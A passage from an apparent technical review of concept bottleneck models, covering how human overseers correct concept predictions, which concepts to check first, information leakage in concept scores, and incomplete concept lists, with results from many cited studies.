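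The drop from 43 corrections to 12 also depends on CUB's species-level concept labels, which are set by majority vote. When Shin and colleagues trained and corrected a model without the vote, neither random selection nor the uncertainty rule reduced the error. Even the benchmark rule, which uses the true labels to pick the concepts with the least accurate scores, helped less than before, and the error began to rise again after about ten corrections.

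The majority vote is also unfair to unusual members of a class. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but a few have white ones. For a bird with white underparts, an intervention helps only if it changes the score to black, the majority's value, which is wrong for that bird. Shin and colleagues give a similar example involving people, in which a model that predicts occupations from photographs recognises an Asian person as a physician only if it first labels them Caucasian. An overseer who entered the person's correct race would make the model's prediction worse.

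### Learning what to ask

Some researchers have looked for better rules by combining the simple ones or by training a model to choose. In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), the model asks the overseer for concept labels, choosing concepts by both their uncertainty and their influence on the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning to Receive Help* that the influence criterion favours concepts that would change the probability of the currently predicted class, but does not guarantee that the change will favour the right class.

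Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built a model called IntCEM that is trained with simulated corrections. It is a kind of concept embedding model, which represents each concept by two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the predicted probability that the concept is present. A correction selects the list for the true value. Each training step simulates between one and six corrections and penalises a wrong answer after them more heavily than a wrong answer before them. A small network also learns to choose which concept to correct next by imitating an oracle that always picks the correction that most raises the probability of the right class. After training, the network chooses without access to the right class.

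On CUB and a set of celebrity photographs, correcting about a quarter of the concepts at random raised IntCEM's accuracy by around 10%. After many random corrections, it outperformed an ordinary concept embedding model corrected in the oracle's order. Its learned choices of which concepts to correct were at least as good as those of *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* and up to about twice as fast to compute. Training a model to respond to corrections may therefore matter as much as choosing the corrections well.

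This responsiveness has drawbacks for an overseer. When the researchers put more weight on quick gains from corrections, the concept scores on CUB became less accurate. Their mean area under the curve (AUC, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance) fell from 93.4 to 89.6. The researchers also found more leakage than in ordinary CBMs and warn that the model responds more strongly to any intervention, including a malicious one. A radiologist's honest mistake would presumably also have a larger effect.

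An overseer needs a rule for when to stop correcting concepts as well as a rule for choosing them. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* counts the corrections needed to turn a wrong answer into the right one, and finds that rules that use both the model's weights and its current scores need fewer than a fixed ranking of concepts by importance. But this test includes only misclassified images and stops once the answer is right, and an overseer doesn't know in advance which images are misclassified or when the answer has become right. In their Sudoku experiment, Skirzyński and colleagues used a stopping rule that people could follow. Checking ends when the model is confident enough, when no remaining concept would change the answer's probability, or when the budget runs out.

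### Making one correction go further

In a standard CBM, correcting "white wing" leaves the score for "white belly" unchanged, although the two often occur together. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds a small network that uses the corrections to update the remaining scores. The network never overwrites a value a person has entered. The uncertainty rule then uses the updated scores to choose the next concept to correct.

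On CUB, where each correction covers a group of concepts, their sequential model needed about 16 corrections to reach 93.9% accuracy with this network and about 24 without it. On a set of animal photographs with 85 attributes, it needed 12 corrections instead of 19 to reach 98%. The network made a larger difference to the concept loss on the animal photographs, which fell to a tenth after about 16 corrections with the network, compared with more than 60 without it.

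Stochastic CBMs also spread a correction to related concepts, using an explicit probability model. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) models the logits of all the concepts with one joint normal distribution. After a correction, each other logit shifts by the size of the correction times its covariance with the corrected logit, divided by the corrected logit's variance. If that ratio is 0.5 for wing and belly, raising the wing logit by 4 raises the belly logit by 2. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes turning the overseer's "yes" or "no" into a number by taking the value that most favours that answer within a range the model's prediction still makes plausible. It compares methods by the area under the intervention curve, which can't be converted into a number of corrections saved. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, spreading corrections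 this way made the concept scores more accurate than those of concept embedding models on both versions of CUB.

CUB is a favourable test for methods that spread a correction to other concepts, because its species-level labels make concepts occur together more regularly than they do in real birds. These methods would also spread mistakes, so a radiologist who enters a bone spur that isn't there could alter several findings she never looked at.

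Corrections made on one image can also be reused on similar ones. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) introduces CB2M, which stores the encoder's representation of each misclassified image together with the corrections a person made. When a new image's representation is close enough to a stored one, CB2M applies the same corrections automatically.

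Steinmann and colleagues tested a memory of past corrections by storing simulated corrections for the CUB test photographs, then running the model on copies altered with blur, noise or changed colours. On the copies that the memory matched, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7% with no further human work. Across all the copies it rose only from 64.8% to 69.1%, which implies that the memory matched roughly one image in twenty. Retraining the CBM on the same corrections reached 74.7%, but a memory is easier to inspect, and a person can delete bad entries. Steinmann and colleagues assume that the stored corrections are right, and they warn that a malicious user could add false ones.

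*Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tree-based method for finding concepts that matter in combination. The method trains small decision trees to imitate the label predictor, using concepts rounded to yes or no. Each image follows one path through each tree, and a path tests at most three concepts. The method ranks the paths by how unevenly they affect the classes, and the overseer checks the concepts on the top path first.

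On a version of CUB with changed backgrounds, the trees needed corrections to 7 of these small sets of concepts to match the accuracy that the original linear label predictor reached after 30. Better choices explain at most part of this reduction, because the trees also replaced the label predictor and took yes/no values instead of percentiles. Without corrections, the trees were less accurate than the linear predictor, at 47.9% against 51.8%.

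Shen and colleagues also tried the tree ranking on news articles and restaurant reviews, where three PhD students labelled the concepts for a small set of misclassified texts. Correcting concepts in the tree ranking's order fixed wrong predictions in fewer rounds than correcting them in random order, while a ranking based on the linear model's weights did worse than random. In one review, the reviewer praised the food and service but complained about loud music. The model predicted five stars instead of four because it had relied on "customer expectations", which the reviewer never mentioned. The tree ranking put that concept in the first set to correct, and one round of corrections fixed the rating.

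### Confident mistakes

Most of these savings depend on the rule selecting a concept that the encoder predicted wrongly. The uncertainty rule does this only if the encoder's wrong predictions tend to be uncertain. When Shin and colleagues made the inputs in their artificial data extremely noisy, this seemed to no longer hold, and the uncertainty rule performed worse than other rules. The expected-change rule has the same weakness because it uses the encoder's own probabilities to estimate which correction is likely. If an imaging artefact caused a spur score of 0.99, both rules would give that concept low priority for correction.

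Steinmann and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in its final answer reveals its errors. They added a coloured patch to the corner of each CUB training image, with one colour per species, and left it out of the test images. Confidence then separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 77.4, down from 83.7 without the patches. On coloured digits with a similar false clue, the AUC was only 65.7. Comparing each image with stored mistakes gave AUCs of 85.1 on CUB with the patches and 83.4 on the digits, but this method required some images without the false clue, so someone must already have noticed the problem.

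An overseer who checks only the concepts the program selects would therefore miss many of the errors she is meant to catch. She could also check a few concepts of her own choosing, but this would use up some of the time saved.

### Handing a concept to an expert

A model can also learn when an expert is likely to do better. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, give each concept predictor a third option besides "yes" and "no", which is to defer to a person. The final answer has the same option. Their training objective counts one point for a mistake by either the model or the expert, plus a fee λ for each deferral. (This λ is unrelated to the weight on the concept loss in joint training.) The best policy under this objective is to defer a concept when

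P(model wrong) > P(expert wrong) + λ.

If the encoder is wrong about a certain kind of spur 30% of the time and the radiologist 20% of the time, the model should defer when λ is 0.05 but not when it is 0.15. Unlike the uncertainty rule, this rule accounts for the expert's weaknesses as well as the model's. It would not defer on a concept that the expert judged less accurately than the encoder, as with the language model that guessed at robots' knees in Skirzyński and colleagues' experiment.

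The penalty for deferring to the human, λ, has a large effect on the result. On artificial data with λ below 0.05, the system handed every final answer to the simulated human and reached 100% accuracy, so the accuracy reflected only that human's skill. Pugnana and colleagues therefore also report coverage, the share of predictions that the model makes itself.

Deferral also requires training examples of the expert's judgements, alongside the true values. Pugnana and colleagues simulated most of these judgements. For the artificial data, they used experts who were right 100%, 80% or 60% of the time, and for CUB they generated random labels based on the annotators' recorded uncertainty. With enough real examples, a model could learn to hand over a kind of film that its encoder gets wrong with high confidence, which the uncertainty rule can't do, but only if such mistakes already appear in its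 training data.

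## When a concept score carries more than the concept

A concept is either true or false, but its score can take any value between 0 and 1. Leakage arises because a model can learn to use small differences between scores to encode other information about the image. A score of 0.6 for "red wing" may therefore not reflect doubt about the wing, which is a problem for any rule that uses scores to choose the most uncertain concept for the overseer to check.

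### Two kinds of leakage

The formal definition uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how far knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is zero when A and B are unrelated, and one bit when A settles a question with two equally likely answers. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's score for it and Y the true answer. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, separates leakage about other concepts from leakage about the answer:

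Leakage about another concept j: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

Leakage about the answer: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

The score for "red wing" leaks if it gives more information about the belly, or about the species, than the wing's real colour does. The comparison with the real colour is necessary because concepts are correlated. Many birds with red wings also have red bellies, so even a wing score that doesn't leak gives some information about the belly.

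### A red wing that names the species

Suppose a test set has 100 photographs, 50 each of two species that both have red wings, and "red wing" is the only concept on the list. The encoder scores the first species at 0.9 and the second at 0.6. Both scores round to a correct "yes", so concept accuracy is 100%. The label predictor outputs the first species when the score is above 0.75 and the second otherwise, so it classifies every photograph correctly. The concept's true value is the same in every photograph, so the mutual information I(C; Y) is zero. But the score determines the species, so I(Ĉ; Y) is one bit.

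An overseer now sets every score to its true value of 1. This removes the gap between the scores, so the model predicts the first species every time and accuracy falls to 50%, even though each value she entered was correct. The uncertainty rule would have made this worse, because it selects the scores of 0.6 first, and correcting those scores causes the errors.

The two species in the example must also differ in some visible way that the concept list leaves out, such as a yellow eyebrow, because otherwise the encoder could not have given them different scores. If the list included the eyebrow, a label predictor that used it could still separate the species after a full correction.

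Joint training favors such a gap. If the encoder would otherwise score both species at 0.9, lowering one score to 0.6 adds about 0.2 to the average concept loss (binary cross-entropy). It can also reduce the task loss by about 0.69, from that of a coin flip to almost zero. The total loss can therefore fall even when λ, the weight on the concept loss, is 1. With λ at 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues chose for birds, the increase in concept loss adds only about 0.002 to the total. The same low weight may explain why corrections failed in one of their knee models.

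### One finding that grades a knee

Two studies in 2021 showed that concept scores in trained models can carry more than the concept. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee-grading models with only one concept each, repeating the experiment for all ten concepts. They compared each model with a benchmark that predicted the grade from the true value of the same concept. A single concept provides little information about the overall grade, so a model whose score carried only that concept should have made large errors.

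| Input to the label predictor | Error (RMSE) with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Scores, sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Scores, independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training and λ at 1, one concept was almost as good as ten, so the score labelled as a bone spur must have contained much of the severity grade. The sequential models came close to the benchmark, though their errors were slightly lower for nine of the ten concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only scheme that achieves the design's goals.

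They also mapped which pixels influenced each concept score in the bird models. The score for wing pattern drew on the whole bird, and the score for leg colour did not depend on the legs, even with independent training. They acknowledge that such maps can mislead, but there is a separate reason to expect this result. CUB's concept labels are set per species, so an encoder that recognises the species from its head can infer the leg colour without looking at the legs.

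### Scores that leak without being trained to

Under sequential training, the encoder is trained without the task labels, but its concept scores can still leak information about them. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested this with handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, trained an encoder on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", and then trained a label predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using those two scores. Both concepts were false for every image, so a predictor given their true values could do no better than 50%, but the one given the encoder's scores was right 69% of the time.

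The scores helped predict whether a digit was odd or even because they measured how closely its image resembled the digit named by the concept. A 9 probably looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the two get different "is a 4" scores even though the correct label for both is "no". Mahinpei and colleagues found that the "is a 4" score closely tracked the main direction in which the digit images vary, and that this direction alone could predict odd or even correctly 86% of the time.

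A second experiment used artificial data in which the answer was "yes" if at least two of three hidden numbers were positive. The concept list covered the signs of only two of the numbers. When those two signs disagree, the answer depends on the third number, so the true concept values allow an AUC of at most 0.875. A jointly trained CBM with the same two concepts reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75.

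The obvious remedies did not work well. Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model an extra unlabelled slot for the missing concept, but the slot did not reliably learn it, and the named scores still carried information beyond their own concepts. They then tried a method that removes correlations between concept representations, but they could still predict each concept from the others' representations, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Rounding the scores to yes or no helps, but a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts can together still carry a lot of information about an image.

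### Passing on only yes or no

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez worked on making the yes/no approach accurate enough to use. Their hard CBM trains the label predictor on true yes/no values. For a new image, the model draws 200 random lists of yes/no values according to the encoder's probabilities, runs the label predictor on each list and averages the results. If a concept scores 0.6, about 60% of the lists have "yes" for that concept, and the label predictor never receives the 0.6 itself.

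A plain hard CBM treats concepts as independent given the image, so it may sample a list of concepts in which an animal has both fur and scales. The autoregressive version predicts each concept using the values it has already sampled. If an overseer corrects "scales" to "yes", the model gives less weight to lists that include fur, even if it predicts fur before scales.

On CUB, Havasi and colleagues counted a bird's concepts as right only if all 112 were right. "Soft" models pass the concept scores themselves to the label predictor.

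| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model with λ at 0.01 identified the species correctly for 82.1% of the birds but predicted every concept correctly for only one in a thousand. The sequential and joint models quickly lost accuracy when an oracle supplied true concept values, and they still made mistakes after every concept was corrected. The hard models improved with corrections, and the autoregressive one did best. The concept list was complete in these experiments, since CUB's species-level labels identify each species. A missing concept makes leakage more useful to a model, but a model can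 come to depend on leaked information even when no concept is missing.

Not all of the hard models' advantage in concept accuracy comes from preventing leakage. The soft independent model and the hard model train their encoders with the same loss, yet their concept accuracy differs by 20 points. The hard model made 150 passes through the training data and the soft one made 60, which probably explains much of the gap. On a second task, predicting a hospital early-warning score from patients' vital signs, all the models trained for 20 passes, and these two both had a concept accuracy of 38.7%. The autoregressive model reached 41.0%.

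On CUB, the hard CBM is about three points less accurate than the most accurate soft model, and the autoregressive one is one point less accurate. The autoregressive model also takes about five times as long to train on CUB, and about seven times as long on the hospital data.

### What number means "yes"

When someone corrects a concept in a soft CBM, they have to replace the old score with a new number. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage leaves this number undefined. The concept loss rewards a score for predicting its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other information. In the worst case, a concept's representation could contain the whole photograph and still predict the concept perfectly. Many different scores then count as "yes", so knowing that the wing is red doesn't determine which one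 to enter.

CBMs set the logit of a corrected concept to the 95th percentile if the correct value is 1 and the 5th percentile if it is 0. They don't get the logit by inverting the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns a logit z into a probability, because probabilities of exactly 1 and 0 correspond to logits of plus and minus infinity.

In the red-wing example, this workaround can enter the wrong species' value. The first species' score of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of about 2.2, and the second's score of 0.6 to about 0.4. If the training data contain the same mix of birds, the 95th percentile is 2.2. So when someone marks the wing of a second-species bird as red, the workaround enters the value that the label predictor associates with the first species. Almudévar and colleagues use Bayes' rule to make the general point that the logits corresponding to "yes" depend on how common each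 logit is, while the workaround takes one extreme value whatever the shape of the distribution.

Their remedy, the minimal CBM, adds a third penalty to the concept and task losses:

γ × Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²

Here tⱼ is +3 if concept j is present and −3 if it is absent, and γ (gamma) sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes every "yes" score towards the same value, and random noise added to the scores in training blurs the small differences that remain. An overseer can then correct a concept by setting its score to +3 for "yes" or −3 for "no". With a strong enough penalty, both red-winged species would score close to +3, and the model would be right half the time before any correction.

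Almudévar and colleagues measured the effect by leaving some known features off the concept lists. They then trained small networks to predict those features from the true concept values, with and without the model's scores. Leakage in the table is the share of the uncertainty about a missing feature that the scores remove and the true concept values do not. In the first two datasets, the task is to name the shape of a simple object in a controlled scene.

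| Dataset | Leakage: CBM | Weak penalty | Strong penalty | Accuracy: CBM | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| Animal photographs | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

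On MPI3D, the ordinary CBM was almost always right, but its named concepts contributed little to that accuracy. An autoregressive CBM, which passes on only yes/no values, was right 24.2% of the time, about the same as the minimal CBM with a strong penalty. The ordinary CBM's other 75 percentage points of accuracy must have come through leakage.

The Shapes3D row shows that a low leakage score can be misleading. With a weak penalty, measured leakage fell to 2.5% while accuracy stayed at 100%, about 70 points above what the concepts alone seem to support. The score measures leakage only of the features that the researchers left out, the floor and wall colours, and not of the shape itself. The small remaining leak was evidently enough to keep accuracy at 100%. On the more varied photographs of CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty hardly reduced leakage.

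Almudévar and colleagues also tested concept corrections on CIFAR-10, CUB and the animal photographs. The ordinary CBM's error sometimes rose after several corrections. Minimal CBMs with a weak or medium penalty gained the most when the oracle corrected only some concepts. On the animal photographs, where there was little leakage to begin with, all the methods performed almost identically. The penalty barely changed concept accuracy. On CUB, the strongest penalty lowered it from 96.3% to 95.8%.

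### Measuring leakage about the answer

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a measure of what the scores reveal about the answer once the true concepts are known:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

H stands for the remaining uncertainty. It is estimated with two classifiers, one that predicts the answer from the true concepts and one that predicts it from the true concepts and the scores together. The estimated leakage is the first classifier's average loss minus the second's. In the red-wing example, the true concept leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species and the score removes all of it, so the leakage is one bit.

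Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. They used 30 levels of leakage and several combinations of noise, sample size and number of concepts. The estimate fell along with the true leakage in nearly every setting. However, some estimates were negative, which true leakage cannot be, and the results depended on the type of classifier. Boosted decision trees were the most reliable. The measure is therefore better suited to comparing two models on the same data than to certifying that one of them is free of leakage.

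### A remedy that raises accuracy

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports a remedy that seems to reduce accuracy little, if at all. It adds a training term that penalises the information that concept scores carry about the input, I(X; Ĉ), and rewards the information they carry about the answer, I(Ĉ; Y). For a soft joint CBM, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7% on CUB, and from 79.7% to as much as 86.0% on photographs of everyday objects. On the animal photographs the changes were small, and some hard models lost about a point.

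The penalty also reduced leakage, measured by an impurity score that rises when a concept's predicted score carries more information about other concepts than its true value does. On CUB, impurity fell from 4.7 to 2.0 for the soft joint CBM and from 8.7 to about 6.1 for IntCEM, the model trained with simulated corrections. Removing the most predictive half of the concepts raised the soft joint CBM's impurity to 16.3 without the penalty and 13.2 with it. As an oracle corrected concepts, accuracy rose steadily in the penalised models but dipped partway through in the unpenalised soft joint CBM.

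The reward for information about the answer makes these results less reassuring than they look. At the weight of 0.5 used in the experiments, a red-wing gap that carries one bit about the species adds one unit of reward and only half a unit of penalty, so only the concept loss discourages it. The impurity score measures leakage between concepts, so it would not detect such a gap. The paper also found that ordinary CBMs held less information about the input than the penalised ones, the reverse of what the penalty should produce. The correction curves did improve, but the reason is unsettled.

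### A check that an assessor can run

Someone assessing a CBM can look for leakage without estimating mutual information. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as accuracy that the concepts cannot account for:

Λ = max(accuracy from predicted concepts − best accuracy from true concepts, 0)

One of their datasets contains small pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories, with eight concepts such as "tops" and "shoes". The concepts sort the ten kinds into only six groups. For example, T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all "tops". Even with the true concepts, the best anyone can do is guess one kind per group, which is right 60% of the time. A standard CBM was right 91.2% of the time, so Λ is about 31 points. Its concept accuracy was 96.7%, so checking that score alone would not have revealed the problem.

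Correcting every concept removes this extra information, because the label predictor then has only the true values to work from. In this experiment, accuracy fell to 60% as more concepts were corrected. Kalampalikis and colleagues removed the leakage by fixing in advance which concepts could influence which kinds of clothing, so that a T-shirt's score depended only on "tops". This lowered accuracy before any corrections to about 57%.

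To run the check, an assessor needs test images with true concept values and a separate classifier trained on such values. The classifier must be flexible enough to predict as well as those values allow, because a weak one would set the ceiling too low and make a model without leakage appear to have it.

A positive Λ is strong evidence of leakage, but a Λ of zero does not rule it out. With all ten concepts, Margeloiu and colleagues' joint knee model had a far larger error than the benchmark using true values, so it would have passed this test, even though its one-concept versions leaked heavily. An assessor could repeat their experiment by retraining the model being assessed with fewer concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues' test, which replaces each score with its rounded value, needs no true concept values, although accuracy can also drop because the label predictor was rarely trained on such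 extreme inputs.

The intervention curve needs checking at every step, because some leaky models lose accuracy partway and recover by the end. Accuracy can also rise steadily in a leaky model, which is why Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign. But a fall can reveal leakage even when the concept list is complete. On CUB the true concepts identify every species, so Λ was zero for Havasi and colleagues' sequential and joint models, and only their falling curves showed that they leaked.

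## When the list of concepts is incomplete

When the list of concepts is complete, a designer can remove leakage with little loss of accuracy, as Havasi and colleagues' hard models showed on CUB. The loss is larger when the list omits something the answer depends on. The model must then either do without that information or obtain it in a form that nobody has named.

### What the true concepts leave open

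Verghese and colleagues call a list of concepts incomplete when

H(Y | C) > 0,

which means that someone who knew every true concept value would still be unsure of the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga uses a narrower definition, under which a list is incomplete only if the input would tell that person something more, so that I(Y; X | C) > 0. The two quantities are related:

H(Y | C) = I(Y; X | C) + H(Y | X, C).

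The last term is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who has the input. For example, two radiologists may grade the same film differently, and seeing more of the film would not resolve their disagreement. Better use of the input can reduce only the first term on the right.

In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) built a task where the amount of missing information is easy to calculate. They defined 256 classes, one for each combination of eight yes/no attributes of celebrity photographs, but gave the models only six of the attributes as concepts. Knowing all six still leaves four possible classes, or up to two bits of uncertainty. If the four are equally likely, a guess is right a quarter of the time.

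Concept lists are usually incomplete, according to Espinosa Zarlenga. Labelling every training example with many concepts is expensive, and designers can't easily know in advance which concepts a task will need. Automatic methods produce longer lists, but the resulting CBMs still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that the lists are still missing something. These methods also need concepts that people can put into words and a general-purpose model that recognises them, requirements that are hard to meet in a specialised field.

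The problem of incomplete concept lists doesn't show up in the most common benchmarks, because the full lists for CUB and the animal photographs contain enough information to identify the class. The knee concept list, which has no entry for bone cysts, is probably more typical.

### What a strict bottleneck costs

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* deletes concepts from both of these benchmarks to measure how much accuracy falls when the list is incomplete. The strict model in the table is a hard CBM, and the other CBM adds 20 unnamed units as a side channel. The figures show accuracy before any corrections, except for the last column, which shows the accuracy of a linear classifier given the true concept values.

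| Concepts on the list | Strict CBM | CBM with side channel | True concepts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, all 112 | 69.6% | 71.8% | 100% |
| Birds, 22 | 47.9% | 68.2% | 84.9% |
| Animals, all 85 | 92.3% | 92.8% | 100% |
| Animals, 9 | 68.2% | 91.8% | 76.2% |

The side channel adds little when the concept list is complete, but it adds about 20 points with an incomplete list of 22 bird concepts and about 24 points with one of nine animal concepts.

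The animal results are worse for human oversight than the bird results. An ordinary network names 92.5% of these animals correctly, while predictions from the true values of the nine concepts are only about 76% accurate. Even if an overseer corrected every concept in the strict model, it would therefore still do much worse than the ordinary network. Corrections can help more with the bird concepts, partly because CUB's species-level labels are so informative about the species.

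### Units that nobody has named

The simplest way to add a side channel is to use a hybrid CBM, in which the encoder outputs some extra numbers alongside the concept scores and the label predictor receives both. Training does not tie the extra numbers to any concept. When Mahinpei and colleagues tried this in the experiment with the unlabelled slot, the slot predicted the missing concept with an average AUC of only 0.4, and results varied widely between training runs.

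Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead start from a network that someone has already trained. For each concept, they use 50 pairs of example images to find the direction in the network's internal representation that separates images with the concept from images without it. An image's concept score is its position along that direction. They train a linear label predictor g on the scores, freeze it, and then train a second linear predictor r on the whole representation to correct the remaining errors:

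prediction = g(concept scores) + r(representation).

On CIFAR-100, the original network was right 70.1% of the time. The version with only g and 170 concepts was right 52.0% of the time, and adding the residual predictor r raised this to 68.0%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried 527 concepts without r, which raised accuracy from 52.0% to 60.0% and closed less than half of the gap to the original network.

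The residual can make it harder to change what the model relies on. In one test, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, while the test photographs of tables did not. Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed the weight linking "dog" to "table" and rescaled the others. Across ten such cases, the edit raised accuracy by about 9 points in the strict version and 6 in the version with the residual, where information about the dog could still reach the answer through r. The difference nearly disappeared in a second test with other concepts, in which 30 volunteers chose what to remove.

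Concept embedding models, such as IntCEM, put the side channel inside the concepts. They mix each concept's vectors for "present" (v⁺) and "absent" (v⁻) according to the predicted probability p:

p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻.

If an overseer changes the model's probability for "red wing" from 0.1 to 1, the label predictor receives v⁺ alone instead of a mixture that is mostly v⁻. But the encoder computes v⁺ from the photograph, so two birds with red wings can have different vectors for "present". That difference can contain information about an eyebrow that isn't on the list, and the correction doesn't remove it. In a strict CBM with leakage, by contrast, a correction overwrites the leaked information along with the score.

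Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also changed the training to make these models respond to corrections. Their procedure, RandInt, sets each concept to its true value with 25% probability at every training step. When it does, the task loss adjusts only the vector for the true value, so the model learns to put useful information there. Without RandInt, corrections helped noticeably less. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues later designed IntCEM partly because RandInt selects concepts as if overseers were equally likely to correct any of them.

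On the celebrity task, accuracy was 24.2% and 25.1% for the two strict CBMs, 30.2% for the hybrid and 30.6% for the concept embedding model. When an oracle corrected concepts, the embedding model improved a good deal, but the corrections had little effect on the hybrid, which still fell short of the embedding model when RandInt was added. Entering wrong values hardly affected the hybrid either. Its concept scores were close to the pseudo-options that Sterz and colleagues warn about, because the label predictor could rely almost entirely on the unnamed units.

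A side channel can improve accuracy even when no concepts are missing. In another of the 2022 tasks, the concept list is complete and the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true. The strict CBMs were right about 51% of the time, and the hybrid and the embedding model about 99%. All of them used a linear label predictor, and no weighted sum of two yes/no values can represent this rule. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, explain that an unnamed unit can get around this limit by encoding a combination such as "the first concept but not the second". A more flexible label predictor would solve the same problem without a side channel, so a designer should try one before concluding that the list is too short.

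### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues in the 2026 paper that the field has been wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. One premise is that people will rarely give up much accuracy for interpretability. If the concept list is incomplete, even perfect concept values would lack some of the information an accurate model needs, so the model must get it from the input. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore recommends that designers control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it.

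The paper calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. They are easiest to state for a hybrid CBM, with R for the unnamed units, Ĉᵢ for the score of concept i, and the subscript −i for all concepts except i:

Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localisation: I(Y; Ĉᵢ | R, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Suppose that "red wing" is the only concept on the list, but the species also depends on a yellow eyebrow. Sufficiency requires the unnamed units to carry the information about the eyebrow. Localisation requires the "red wing" score to contribute as much information about the species as the wing's real colour does. If the unnamed units also encoded the wing's colour, the score would add nothing to the information they already carry, and correcting the score might not change the predicted species.

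As the paper acknowledges, a model can meet both conditions and still not be correctable, because the label predictor must also use the scores. Verghese and colleagues later proved that corrections can do harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency very nearly holds.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a third term to the concept and task losses:

L_int = average of TaskLoss(f(c, R), y).

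An extra loss term penalises the label predictor f for wrong answers when it receives the true value of every concept, together with the unnamed units as the encoder computed them. Independent training is the extreme case, in which this term outweighs all the others. RandInt approximates the term by correcting a random selection of concepts. In a concept embedding model, adding the term increased training time by only about 10%.

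The link to sufficiency takes a few steps. With a flexible enough label predictor, the lowest value that L_int can reach for a given encoder is the uncertainty left after seeing the true concepts and the unnamed units:

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so the encoder can reduce the loss only by increasing I(Y; R | C). This quantity is at most I(Y; X | C), and sufficiency means reaching that maximum. The proof assumes that a correction replaces the concept scores and leaves the unnamed units unchanged.

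No such proof exists for localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga offers a hypothesis based on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions. During the L_int step, the true wing colour is already in its slot, so it would be redundant for the encoder to store it among the unnamed units too. The label predictor should then learn to read the colour from that slot.

### Twenty-two bird concepts

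The main experiments use 22 concepts from seven of CUB's 28 concept groups, chosen at random. Several leaky models responded well to an oracle's corrections without L_int, including concept embedding models with RandInt and hybrids with few unnamed units. Others barely responded, including a hybrid with 500 unnamed units, concept embedding models without RandInt and a jointly trained CBM that passes on logits.

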